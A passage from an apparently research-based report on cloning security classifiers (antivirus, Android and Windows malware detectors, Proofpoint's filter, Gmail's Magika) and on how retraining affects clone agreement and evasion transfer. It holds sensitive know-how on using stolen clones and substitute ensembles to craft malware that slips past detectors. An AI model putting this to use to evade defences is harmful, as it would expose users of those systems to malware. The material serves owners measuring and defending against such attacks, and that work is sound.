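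Attacking the target directly succeeded more often than attacking through a clone, for both the stand-alone models and the antivirus products, but it was much slower. The researchers stopped one run against AV4 after 24 hours, before it had finished.

The results also depended on whether the product could contact its vendor's servers. This table shows detection rates for the slow method and the clone with public data.

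| Product | Unaltered, offline | Altered, offline | Unaltered, online | Altered, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 89.0% | 56.2% | 88.9% | 58.2% |
| AV2 | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 97.8% |
| AV3 | 77.1% | 47.7% | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| AV4 | 82.5% | 76.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Once online, AV4 detected nearly everything, and AV3 detected far more than it had offline. The clones were copies of the offline products, which were weaker than what most customers use. An assessor should therefore test a clone against the target in its normal configuration.

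### The Proofpoint email filter

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security copied part of a commercial email filter. The US research organisation MITRE lists the case as an exercise rather than a criminal incident in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Proofpoint's filter wrote scores into the headers of the emails it processed. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's record of the vulnerability, says that anyone who collected these scores could build a "copy-cat" model and use it to write emails that scored better. Outsiders could get the scores from bounce messages, which some customers' mail servers returned when an email's recipient didn't exist.

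The researchers copied one of the filter's scores rather than its final decision. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the steps from MITRE's entry, describes a neural network trained on the words of each email to predict a score called "mlxlogscore". The score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails.

The accounts differ on how much this achieved. According to MITRE, the researchers used what they learned to get malicious emails past the live system. The government record mentions delivery only as the attacker's goal. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that the copied score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam. It also says that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine that adjusted in real time for each recipient.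 Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, although a vendor has an interest in a low rating.

Proofpoint advised customers to reject email to nonexistent recipients before it reached their own servers, which prevents the revealing bounce messages, and offered the option of removing the scores from headers. It did not announce a new model. These changes to settings make it harder to collect more scores, but they don't affect a clone that someone has already trained.

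None of these accounts gives an agreement figure or the number of emails the researchers used. The case is good evidence that exposed scores can make a live filter easier to study, but it can't show how closely a clone has to match the filter.

### Whether 90% is enough

On real traffic, 90% agreement is very poor. In the example at the start of this section, a clone with 90% agreement differs from the target on 10,000 of 100,000 files. The target flags only 1,049 files, so the clone must flag at least 8,951 that the target passes. On a test set with plenty of malware, 90% can be respectable, but whether it is enough depends on the purpose.

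Someone who wants their own malware detector needs a high detection rate at a false-positive rate that users will tolerate. They don't need agreement with a target, and may be able to train such a detector on labelled public files without cloning anything. Ali and Eshete suggest that a clone with more than 90% agreement endangers the owner's intellectual property, but they offer that figure as an example and don't test it.

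Many people who copy security classifiers want to evade them. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports that attackers steal a model as a step towards evading it. Against the antivirus products, clones with 79%, 90% and 97% agreement were about equally useful for evasion. The type of target, the method of alteration and the internet connection all mattered more than the clone's agreement, so 79% isn't a threshold that attackers can rely on or that should worry owners.

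A copier may also want to test malware privately on the clone to predict whether the target would miss it. Two clones with almost the same agreement differed greatly in how well they predicted this. The decision-tree clone of Ember agreed with its target on 97.3% of files, and Ember missed at least 54% of the malicious files that the clone missed. The AV1 clone agreed with its target on 97.4% of files, but AV1 missed only about 5% of the malicious files that its clone missed. That is still about twice AV1's ordinary miss rate of 2.5%, so the clone had some predictive value. These figures apply to ordinary malware, and the researchers did not report them for altered files.

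The evidence on antivirus products is thin. The evasion results come from one research group and four unnamed products, and the researchers ran the antivirus attacks only once because the attacks were so slow. They also measured agreement at a 1% false-positive rate, while the products' own rates on the test files were between 0% and 0.4%. In her doctoral thesis, *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Rigaki (2025) asks whether another metric would predict a clone's usefulness for evasion better than agreement does.

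With the true labels and the target's answers, the target's owner can measure what fraction of the malicious files missed by the target a clone also misses, and what fraction of the clone's misses the target shares. A few hundred missed files are enough for a rough estimate. If the target has missed fewer than that, the test set is too easy to show whether a clone has copied the target's mistakes.

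## Measuring how far a retrained target has moved from its clone

When the owner updates the target, an existing clone's agreement with the new version depends on how much the update changed, and the copier may not know the update happened.

Three changes can happen at once, and each needs its own measurement:

- The world drifts as new kinds of input arrive, such as a new malware family. Running one fixed model on older and newer inputs shows how much task accuracy this costs.
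- The owner updates the target. Running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing their labels gives the version agreement, which doesn't require the true labels.
- The frozen clone falls behind. Comparing it with the current target on current inputs shows by how much.

A target model and the inputs it receives can change independently. An owner may update the model to make it faster while the inputs stay the same. Agreement between a clone and its target can also drop when only the inputs change. Suppose a clone agrees with a spam filter on 99% of familiar messages but only 80% of a new kind. If the new kind grows from 5% to 30% of the traffic, overall agreement drops from about 98% to 93%.

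A clone with poor accuracy on new malware may still be a faithful copy of its target, because the target may miss the same samples.

### What an update can alter

Security companies update their models because threats keep changing, as Krisiloff (2019) explains in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, based on experience at the security firm FireEye. But new data is rarely the only difference between two versions. *Launch and Iterate*, a paper on successive versions of the same model, also lists new features and improvements to the model and its learning algorithm. Many of the resulting label changes bring no overall improvement, because the new version corrects one error and introduces another. The paper calls these changes unnecessary churn.

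Churn can occur without new data. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new network design, trained on the same data, can make fewer mistakes overall and still fail on inputs that the old one got right. Changing the random seed, which fixes the chance element in training, can also cause churn. Repeated runs in Jagielski and colleagues' clothing-picture experiments agreed roughly 93% of the time, which suggests that an owner who retrains from scratch may change several percent of the labels by chance.

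The owner can also change only the model's decision threshold. Suppose a malware scanner flags 1,049 of 100,000 files, and its owner raises the threshold so that it flags only 900 of them. Version agreement is 99.85%, but 14% of the previously flagged files now pass. A copier whose clone produces scores could easily match this update by moving the clone's threshold too.

A model update can have the same effect by accident. Many customers of Sift, a fraud-detection company, act automatically on the cases it scores as riskiest. Sift's *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* explains that a new model may detect fraud better and still disrupt these customers, because a fixed cut-off catches a different share of cases when the scores are distributed differently.

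Changes to the set of labels are harder to follow. If the owner adds a class, an old clone can never output that label, so it disagrees with the new version on every input that the new version puts in that class. The owner may also withdraw the service. Liang and colleagues note that Microsoft did this with its emotion-recognition service to prevent misuse. A clone of that service could still classify photographs, but there is no longer a current target to compare it with.

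### Version agreement of commercial services

HAPI is a public collection of about 1.76 million queries to commercial services, with the services' answers from 2020 to 2022. Liang and colleagues used it to compare the labels a service gave the same inputs in different years. The RAFDB, EXPW and FER+ datasets contain photographs of faces, and IMDB contains film reviews.

| Service and inputs | Years | Version agreement | Change in accuracy (points) |
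|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, RAFDB | 2020–2021 | 99.76% | −0.01 |
| Microsoft, EXPW | 2020–2021 | 99.44% | +0.03 |
| Microsoft, FER+ | 2020–2021 | 96.07% | +3.03 |
| Google, EXPW | 2020–2021 | 90.83% | not given |
| Amazon, IMDB | 2020–2021 | 83.20% | −1.08 |
| Amazon, IMDB | 2021–2022 | 99.41% | +0.12 |

All the other combinations of emotion-recognition service and photo collection that they examined stayed above 99%.

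Most of these services had probably changed little or not at all in the year between the two measurements. On RAFDB, Microsoft's scores moved by an average of only 0.002, whereas retraining a network normally shifts almost every score a little. We therefore can't conclude that retraining usually preserves 99% of a model's labels. The lower figures are a better guide to what a substantial update can do, but there are only three of them.

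How often two versions of a service agree also depends on the inputs. Over the same year, Microsoft's service changed about 0.2% of its labels on RAFDB and 3.9% on FER+. Liang and colleagues suspect that Microsoft trained the new version on data resembling FER+. Someone with a clone who tested only on RAFDB photographs would have missed most of the change.

A change in accuracy doesn't reliably show how many labels changed. On FER+, accuracy rose by 3.03 points while 3.93% of the labels changed, so at least 77% of the changes corrected a mistake. Amazon's accuracy on film reviews fell by only about one point, although almost 17% of the labels changed. HAPI records only "positive" or "negative" for these reviews, so every change either corrected a mistake or introduced one. About 8.9% of the labels went from right to wrong, and about 7.9% went from wrong to right.

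Liang and colleagues also report that agreement between clone and target rose by 5.93 points on FER+ and fell by 2.43 points on IMDB from 2020 to 2021. They built new clones from each year's answers, so these figures measure how easy each version of the target was to copy, not how well a 2020 clone would have matched the 2021 target.

### What a clone keeps after one update

If a clone agrees with the old version on a fraction a of inputs, and the old and new versions agree with each other on a fraction v, then the clone's agreement with the new version lies between a + v − 1 and 1 − |a − v| (the triangle bound). The next table applies this bound to a rough clone and a close one. Both are hypothetical, since Liang and colleagues' clones of Microsoft's emotion service reached only about 84%.

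| Version agreement | 90% clone afterwards | 99% clone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 96.1% (Microsoft, FER+) | 86–94% | 95–97% |
| 90.8% (Google, EXPW) | 81–99% | 90–92% |
| 83.2% (Amazon, IMDB, 2020–2021) | 73–93% | 82–84% |

The 99% clone disagrees with the new version about as often as the old version does. The 90% clone's agreement with the new version depends on which inputs it and the old version disagreed on. If the update changed the outputs on those same inputs, the clone may match the new version better than it matched the old one.

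Agreement between a clone and its target can rise after an update that mainly corrects the target's mistakes. A clone that is more accurate than its target, like Oliynyk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clone, already avoids some of those mistakes, so the update moves the target towards it. Even if overall agreement rises, the update hurts someone who wanted to exploit the old mistakes.

If a two-class clone's disagreements have nothing to do with the update, its expected agreement afterwards is:

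a × v + (1 − a) × (1 − v)

The second term covers inputs on which the clone disagreed with the old version and the update changed the label to match the clone's. After a change as large as Amazon's, the 90% clone would match the new version on about 77% of inputs and the 99% clone on about 83%, so the gap between them would shrink from nine points to six.

Gaining those nine points can take many more queries. On the curve fitted earlier to plain training on CIFAR-10, 90% agreement took about 6,300 queries and 99% took about 520,000. CIFAR-10 is a different task from film reviews, so the comparison is only illustrative, but at those rates a copier would have made over half a million extra queries for a clone that now agrees with its target 83% of the time. A new clone made after the update with about 6,300 queries would agree with it 90% of the time.

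Extra agreement still has some value as a reserve. If the copier needs 80% agreement, the 99% clone will still be good enough after the Amazon-sized update, but the 90% clone probably won't be. If the copier needs 90%, the 99% clone will fall short. Any clone that starts with more than 93.2% agreement must drop below 90%, because it matches the old version too closely. Before a large update, the last few points of agreement are therefore worth pursuing only if the copier needs the clone immediately or can accept much lower agreement later.

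A small update leaves a clone almost as accurate as before. In the following year, Amazon's new version agreed with the old one on 99.4% of labels, so a clone that matched the old version 99% of the time would still match the new one at least 98.4% of the time. But an outsider rarely knows whether the next update will be large or small. Amazon's service changed 16.8% of its labels in one year and 0.6% in the next, so an average of the two would have been a poor forecast for either year.

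### Several updates in a row

Each update can reduce a clone's agreement by at most 1 − v, so after several updates the agreement is at least its starting value minus the sum of the 1 − v values. A clone that agreed with Amazon's 2020 service on 99% of the film reviews would still agree with the 2022 version on at least 99 − 16.8 − 0.6 = 81.6% of them.

The true figure sinks to this minimum only if every change takes the target further from the clone. In practice, some changes reverse earlier ones. With two classes, an input that changes label twice is back where it started. If every update changes a random share 1 − v of the labels, independently of earlier updates, then the agreement between the original version and the version k updates later is:

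(1 + (2v − 1)^k) / 2

Real updates are less random than this, because some inputs are much more likely to change than others. An email that scores far above the threshold will probably remain spam after any reasonable update, while one just above it may change sides every time. If only a share B of inputs is close enough to the boundary to change, and each update switches a share q of those, the agreement is:

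1 − B × (1 − (1 − 2q)^k) / 2

The table compares three cases in which every update changes 4% of the labels. In the last column, 10% of the inputs are borderline and each update changes the labels of 40% of them.

| Updates | No label ever changes back | Random changes | Only borderline inputs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 92% | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 84% | 85.8% | 95.0% |
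| 12 | 52% | 68.4% | 95.0% |

If retraining changes only borderline cases, the clone's loss of agreement with the target levels off at 5%, half the share of cases that are borderline. A clone that started at 99% agreement would stay between 94% and 96%, however many updates followed. It would still match the target on every clear case it had copied correctly.

Drift can break this pattern. When malware changes, the owner shifts the boundary to follow it, and there is no reason to expect those shifts to reverse. New inputs may also land where the old boundary was never well defined. Accuracy doesn't necessarily fall evenly across inputs. *Measuring the Speed of the Red Queens Race* (Harang, 2018) shows a malware model that, after six weeks, made significant errors on some clusters of files but was still mostly right on others.

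An owner can measure long-run change by keeping the old versions and running the oldest and newest on the same current inputs. This is safer than estimating it by multiplying or adding the figures for single updates.

### Old malware models on new malware

A frozen clone is much like a detector that nobody retrains. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, found such static models far less accurate than retrained ones. Measuring the decline requires files with reliable dates, which are scarce. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that malware creation dates are generally unavailable.

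In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless Windows programs for each day from July to December 2019, dating each file by when it reached the antivirus company Avast. They trained neural networks on successive four-week periods and tested them on later weeks, with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

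In the October weeks, models trained in July and early August detected only 60% to 75% of the malware, while models trained in September detected more than 95%. The decline wasn't steady. Even old models detected more than 80% again in a test week at the end of November, so a model's age alone is a poor measure of how badly it will do in a particular week.

These figures measure how well old models detect new malware. The experiment had no clone, so a fall to 60% detection doesn't mean that a clone's agreement with its target would fall to 60%. If the owner never updated the target, a perfect clone's detection rate would fall along with the target's, and the two would still agree completely.

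However, the old and recent models faced the same October malware, so we can use the triangle bound to calculate a range for version agreement from their detection rates. If one model detects 60% of the malware and the other 95%, they disagree on between 35% and 45% of it. If the rates are 75% and 95%, they disagree on between 20% and 30%. Version agreement on malware was therefore between 55% and 80%, and a perfect clone of an old model would have had the same agreement with a recent one.

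The models hardly differed on harmless files, because two models that each flag 0.1% of such files can disagree on at most 0.2% of them. If 1% of all files were malicious, overall agreement between versions would exceed 99% even at the lowest agreement in the range for malware, which would hide the change.

### Detectors before and after an update

In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated detectors every three months and counted the malicious apps that one version caught and the next missed. They used two app collections, ELSA (2017 to 2019) and TESSERACT (2014 to 2018). The table gives average results for a small neural network on apps from the current and earlier periods.

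| How the researchers updated the detector | Malware newly missed, ELSA | Malware newly missed, TESSERACT | Harmless apps newly flagged, ELSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained further on new and all earlier data | 1.16% | 0.54% | 0.23% |
| Trained further on new data only | 3.17% | 2.92% | 0.48% |
| New data only, with a penalty for changed answers | 1.05% | 1.75% | 0.13% |

Most of the specialised methods for learning from new data without forgetting the old did little better than training on new data alone. In three of five cases, their rate of newly missed malware on ELSA was 3.4% to 3.5%. The rate also depends on the type of detector. It reached 6.4% for a linear model on ELSA, so an exact copy of a linear detector, which is easy to make, may also go out of date faster.

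These percentages leave out the malware that an update newly catches. If the detection rate doesn't fall, an update must correct at least as many misses as it introduces, so the total change is at least twice the figure in the table. On ELSA, the old and new versions would then agree on at most 97.7% of malware after a single three-month update trained on all the data, and at most 93.7% after one trained on new data only.

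The penalty in the last row discourages the new version from departing from the old version's scores, especially on apps that the old version got right. *Launch and Iterate* also proposes training a new version to stay close to the old one. Customers benefit because known malware is less likely to go undetected after an update. But an old clone also matches a more stable target better after retraining, so owners have to weigh this against the benefit to customers. Stability also lowered the detection rate on TESSERACT, from 84.9% with training on new data alone to 81.3%.

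### How often antivirus verdicts change

Antivirus products also use signatures and hand-written rules, so their verdicts can change even when no model does. In *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes*, Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2014) used VirusTotal to scan 2,185 malicious files repeatedly over 135 days with the signature-based engines of 46 antivirus products. They counted the files that an engine detected one day and missed the next.

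Six engines never lost a detection, and half of the 46 lost at most 15 files, or 0.7%. Two of the worst were CAT-QuickHeal, which lost 1,643 files, nearly all of them only once, and MicroWorld-eScan, which lost 2,023, each more than ten times on average. A count of changes can mislead because it would make eScan look about 13 times as unstable as CAT-QuickHeal, even though many of eScan's changes reversed earlier ones.

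How far a clone falls behind its target also depends on the kind of label it copies. F-Secure changed the names it gave to detected malware 2,898 times, but only five files went from detected to undetected. On this malware, a clone that copied its malicious-or-harmless verdicts would have stayed almost current, while one that copied the names would have become outdated. More recently, *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* found that automatically assigned family names still change over time.

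In a larger study, *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) submitted 14,423 files to VirusTotal every day for over a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines. About half of the files had at least one malicious verdict on the first day. The researchers counted 2.57 million changes in about 342 million verdicts, or roughly 0.75%, so verdicts on consecutive days agreed about 99.25% of the time.

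At that rate, every verdict could change within about 133 days if none ever changed back, but 68% of the changes belonged to short-lived switches, in which an engine changed its verdict and reversed it the next day. Three engines made more than a third of the changes. The five steadiest engines together kept the same verdicts on 88% of the files from the first day to the last. Steady verdicts don't prove that an engine is good, since one of those five labeled every file harmless.

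About 67% of the changes came with an engine update, but in 15% of cases the engine's version number and update date were the same as the day before. Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain these changes, and repeating a query resolved very few of them. A copier who notices a changed verdict therefore can't be sure the target has been retrained, and an owner who measures agreement between versions should first check how often a single version changes its verdict on the same file. The researchers suggest submitting a file on three consecutive days to identify the short-lived switches.

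These engines also differ from the products that customers install, and VirusTotal can change the labels a copier receives by switching to a different version of an engine. *Maat* (2020), a study of Android malware labelling, reports that BitDefender's labels were more accurate in 2018, before VirusTotal made such a switch.

The same study found that only 15% of apps had exactly the same set of verdicts two weeks apart in April 2019. Individual scanners could still have changed few of their verdicts. If 65 scanners acted independently and each changed 3% of its verdicts, only about 14% of apps would keep the same set.

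The rule for combining verdicts can make a target far more stable than the individual scanners it relies on. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) describes an app whose number of malicious verdicts stayed the same because two scanners changed their verdicts in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues tested such rules on their year of data. When a single malicious verdict was enough to label a file malicious, 41.6% of the files changed label at least once, compared with only 3.1% when the rule required two. A clone of the two-verdict rule could therefore remain accurate for months while the underlying scanners changed every day.

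## Testing whether an outdated clone is still useful

Retraining the target can greatly reduce a clone's agreement with it while barely affecting the clone's usefulness, or the reverse. The difference matters most to people who copy a classifier to evade it, because they depend on the transfer rate (how often inputs that fool the clone also fool the target). That rate is high only if the clone and the target share weaknesses.

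A linear spam filter shows why a clone's agreement with its target doesn't reliably indicate whether attacks transfer. Suppose one feature lowers the spam score of any message containing it by 3 points. If the owner lowers the filter's threshold by half a point, messages that scored less than half a point below the old threshold become spam, and an old clone loses agreement. The weakness remains, though, because the feature still lowers a message's score by 3 points. If the owner instead keeps the threshold and sets that feature's weight to zero, and few ordinary messages contain the feature, almost no labels change. The clone's agreement stays near 100%, but inputs that relied on the feature to evade the filter stop working.

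Neural networks have no single weight of this kind, but their gradients play a similar role. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that attacks transfer best between models whose gradients are aligned, meaning that the same small changes to an input move both models' scores in the same direction.

### Three models to compare

To test an outdated clone, the tester freezes it, builds a set of inputs that fool it, and runs them on three models without adjusting them in between:

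- The old version of the target shows how well the clone worked when it was new.
- The new version shows what still works.
- An unrelated model, trained for the same task without the target's answers, shows how much would work against almost any such model.

The share of the clone's specific advantage that survived the update is then:

(new − unrelated) / (old − unrelated)

Suppose the inputs fool the old version 80% of the time, the new version 50% and the unrelated model 40%. Comparing only the two versions suggests that the clone kept more than half of its value. By the formula, it kept only a quarter, because most of the inputs that still work would also fool an unrelated model. With 200 inputs, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 10-point gap between the new version and the unrelated model is barely large enough to rule out chance. With 1,000 inputs, the standard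 error falls to about 1.6 points.

Another useful test is to build inputs with the unrelated model and try them on the new version. If they work as well as the clone's inputs, the clone isn't worth keeping. In Rigaki and Garcia's antivirus tests, public classifiers worked about as well as clones.

The choice of malware can distort the result. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked Android malware detectors using only apps that every detector under comparison caught in unaltered form. Without that restriction, malware that the new version misses anyway would count as a success for the clone. The age of the malware also matters, since their attack succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the detectors' training year and 95.4% of malware from three years later. A tester who used old malware against the old version and new malware against the new one could therefore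 mistake the effect of drift for an improvement in the clone.

The test should also include inputs that failed against the old version. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* shows that an updated model can resist more attacks on average and still be fooled by some that the old version resisted.

### A new seed on the same data

How useful an outdated clone remains depends on how the owner retrains the original model. The owner can train again on the same data with a new random seed, add new real-world data, or add samples of the attack itself. The clearest measurement is for a new seed, on a classifier in everyday use.

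Gmail sends attachments to scanners that specialise in particular file types. Magika, a neural network made by Google, helps choose the scanner by identifying the file's type. A malicious file that fools Magika may therefore reach a scanner that isn't built to catch it. Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail ran, so any attacker had the equivalent of a perfect clone. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) altered 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised, and counted how many it then misidentified.

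With 10 bytes changed, the reported success rate against the known model is 90%. It fell to 35% when the files were prepared on one model and tried on another trained with a different seed. The true drop may be slightly larger, because the curve for the known model already reaches 90% at five bytes.

Agreement would barely have reflected this drop in successful attacks. Models of this design classify about 99% of ordinary files correctly, so any two of them agree on at least about 98%. A clone that matched the old model perfectly would therefore have lost at most about two percentage points of agreement with the new one, while losing more than half of its successful attacks. Jagielski and colleagues' clothing-picture clones showed a smaller gap between agreement and attack success.

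However, attackers could recover much of the loss. When Nasr and colleagues prepared files against several models with different seeds instead of one, far more of the files fooled the target. Adding a single model made a clear difference, and with many models the success rate approached that of attacking the target directly. None of these substitute models had learned from the target's answers, but they shared weaknesses with it because they had the same design and similar training data.

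Ding and colleagues expect the same of image classifiers. They argue that retraining with new starting weights or a new batch order won't protect an owner whose model has leaked, because models trained on the same data tend to end up alike. They also consider an attacker who uses several past versions together, an attack they call compound transfer. By the same reasoning, a copier who keeps clones of several old versions may do better against the next version than one who has only the latest clone. Ding and colleagues propose adding a different set of irrelevant images to each version's training data, chosen so that the versions develop different weaknesses. This method resisted attacks better than the alternatives on three image tasks.

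### The defence that Gmail adopted

To make Gmail's private model differ from the public one, Nasr and colleagues tried changing the private model's design, changing which parts of a file it reads, and training the public model so that its gradients pointed away from the private model's. Each change reduced transfer from a single substitute, but attackers who trained more models regained much of the lost success. When the private model read different parts of the file, an attacker with up to 4,096 models raised the success rate back above 90%.

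Training the private model on attack samples protected it only against attacks no larger than those it was trained on. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the samples had up to 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% with 15.

The deployed defence scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally applies at least ten. The researchers gave the attacker 512 substitute models, trained with other keys and seeds. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time, and some of those successes may have been ordinary errors by the model. A single round adds less than a microsecond per file and lowers accuracy only slightly, but further rounds make the model much less accurate.

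The defence doesn't stop someone who obtains the key or can query the live system often enough to attack it directly. But it could help to make clones outdated if the owner changed the key at every retraining. The substitutes in the test had different keys from the target, so there should be little transfer from clones of earlier versions. Nasr and colleagues didn't test a series of such updates.

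### New data from the world

Owners usually retrain security classifiers on new data, so a test that changes only the seed leaves out the most common kind of update. McFadden and colleagues provide two partial measurements, using Android apps from 2021 to 2024 and seven types of detector.

In one experiment, the attacker prepared altered apps on a separate model and then tried them on the target without adapting them. The table shows how often they worked.

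| Difference between the attacker's model and the target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Different apps from the same year | 59.4% |
| Apps from different years | 59.4% |
| Different type of detector | 44.7% |
| Different year, type and set of features | 41.3% |

A year's difference in training data had no measurable effect, although the margin of error was about 4 points either way. Using a different type of detector had a much larger effect. This suggests that an owner who only adds recent data may leave most of the old weaknesses in place.

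The experiment does not fully test outdated clones, because in half of the pairs from different years the attacker's model was newer than the target. The attacker's models had also learned from labelled apps instead of the target's answers, so they were unrelated models of the same design. A faithful clone might start well above 59% and fall further.

The other experiment followed detectors over time. McFadden and colleagues trained an automated attacker once, then ran it unchanged against detectors that their owners maintained in different ways. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

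| Maintenance of the detector | Average F1 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 93.9% |
| New apps every month | 49.8 | 88.5% |
| Attack samples once, at the start | 29.5 | 0.4% |
| Attack samples once, then new apps every month | 47.9 | 20.6% |
| New apps and new attack samples every month | 49.0 | 0.8% |

Monthly updates nearly doubled F1, so the detectors must have changed many of their labels, but attack success fell by only about 5 points. The updates also weakened protection that the owner had added. A detector trained on attack samples at the start let through 0.4% of attacks if it was never updated, and 20.6% if it was later updated with only ordinary new apps.

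This attacker could submit each app to the current detector up to 20 times and alter it after each failure, which an attacker with only an outdated clone cannot do. Its success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for inputs prepared entirely in advance.

### The attacker's own samples

An owner who catches some of the altered malware can add it to the detector's training data. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, ran an early, much-simplified version of the contest that follows between owner and attacker. Their system, MalGAN, trained a clone on a malware detector's outputs, then used the clone to train a second network to alter malware so that it got past the detector. The detector caught about 95% of the test malware before alteration and 0.2% afterwards.

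Hu and Tan then retrained the detector on the altered samples, and it caught all of them, including those made from test programs. After the attacker refitted both networks to the retrained detector, it caught none. They repeated the cycle ten times and got the same result each time.

In each cycle, retraining stopped the old attack completely, but only until the attacker could query the new detector. Hu and Tan didn't test whether the old clone could have guided a new attack without those queries, so the experiment shows only that the altered samples went out of date. The setting also favoured the attacker, because the attacker knew the 160 yes-or-no features the detector used to judge each program, and the researchers altered lists of features without building working programs.

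Newer results are better for owners. In each of 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker, added all its successful samples to the detector's training data and retrained the detector. By the end, even an attacker with full access to the detector succeeded on an average of only 9.9% of malware across the seven detector types. One likely reason is that the detector learned from a much wider variety of attacks. However, the retraining also lowered F1 in the first month of use from 80.4 to 74.8.

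However, the protection mainly covered alterations the detectors had been trained against. In another test, the researchers trained the detectors against half of the alterations available to the attacker. Attacks limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while attacks that could use all the alterations succeeded 91.3%. A clone may therefore become useful again when the attacker finds a new way to alter files, even if the target has been trained to resist the old ways.

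### Targets that keep changing

Some defences switch between several models or replace them often to make every clone outdated. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four of these moving-target defences on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs. Attacks prepared on substitute models trained on the defences' answers succeeded on average 56% and 50% of the time on the Android collections. They succeeded 13% of the time on the Windows programs, where the attacker could make fewer kinds of change. Attackers who queried the defences directly had higher average success rates, between 69% and 90%.

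Rashid and Such also submitted each successful sample 100 times to the same defence to measure how long an attack keeps working as the target changes. Samples from the substitute models worked every time against three of the four defences. Against the fourth, StratDef, which picks from several different types of model for each query, they worked 53% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the collection.

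Two of the defences hardly changed models, because one replaced them only when the system was idle and the other settled on a single model. A third, Morphence, replaced its models after a fixed number of queries, which Rashid and Such could estimate by watching when the answers changed. They recommend using different types of model and changing them on a schedule that users' queries can't influence.

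Ordinary retraining, even every day, does little to outdate a clone if each new version of the model has the same weaknesses. An owner can check for this by measuring transfer between successive versions before relying on a faster schedule.

### Transfer between unrelated detectors

Attacks on malware detectors don't always transfer as well as these figures suggest. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, altered Windows malware to get past one detector and then tested it on two others. The three detectors were a neural network that reads raw bytes, a set of decision trees that uses summary statistics, and a detector that compares files with a list of known malware. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught before and after the alterations.

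| Detector under attack | Neural network | Decision trees | Comparison with known files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Decision trees | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| Comparison with known files | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

The detector under attack lost between 14 and 83 points, while the others lost at most 10. The starting figures differ between rows because the researchers' software couldn't process every program for every attack. The last column also overstates how well the comparison method would work in practice, because the method's list contained the original of every altered file, and a real list wouldn't include malware that nobody had seen before.

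These three detectors examine quite different things, whereas McFadden and colleagues' detectors all used related lists of app features. That probably explains much of the difference in results, and it is why the unrelated model in the test needs to be chosen carefully. If attacks hardly transfer to unrelated detectors, a clone gives its owner something that public models can't, and an update that breaks the clone is a real setback. The setback is smaller if 40% of attacks transfer anyway.

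Combining detectors also reduces the drop in detection. On the programs that Salman and colleagues could process for all three attacks, a majority vote caught 94% of the original malware and 76% after the attack on the neural network. The network's own detection rate fell from 76% to 40% on the same programs.

### The missing experiment

Retraining on new data has been tested least, although most owners of security classifiers do it. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) say that the resistance of drift-adapting detectors to attack is unexplored. They attacked five monthly versions of a Windows malware detector, and one realistic attack succeeded 13% of the time before they added defences. But that attacker could query the detector and see its scores, so the result doesn't show whether a clone of one month's version would still have been useful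 the next month.

An experiment to fill the gap would start with a detector trained on files up to a certain date. The researchers would clone it through queries and then freeze the clone. Each month, they would retrain the detector on new files, leaving out any attack samples. They would then use the clone to alter that month's malware and test the altered files on the original detector, the current one and an unrelated one, with no further queries to any of them. Measuring how often the clone agrees with the current detector each month would show whether agreement predicts transfer.

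The experiment also needs a second set of detectors, retrained each month on the original data with only the seed changed. Without them, the researchers couldn't tell how much of any loss in success came from the new files. If a new seed alone reduced success from 90% to 35%, as with Magika, and a new seed with new files reduced it to 30%, the new files would account for only 5 points of the loss. An owner who has kept old versions and dated files already has most of what the experiment requires.

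## Weighing the retraining schedule against the cost of a new clone

Three numbers give a first estimate of whether a copier can keep up with a changing target: the queries the clone needs (n), the queries the copier can send per day (q), and the days between updates (R). Collecting the answers takes n/q days, so a copier who starts just after an update has R − n/q days to use the clone before the next update.

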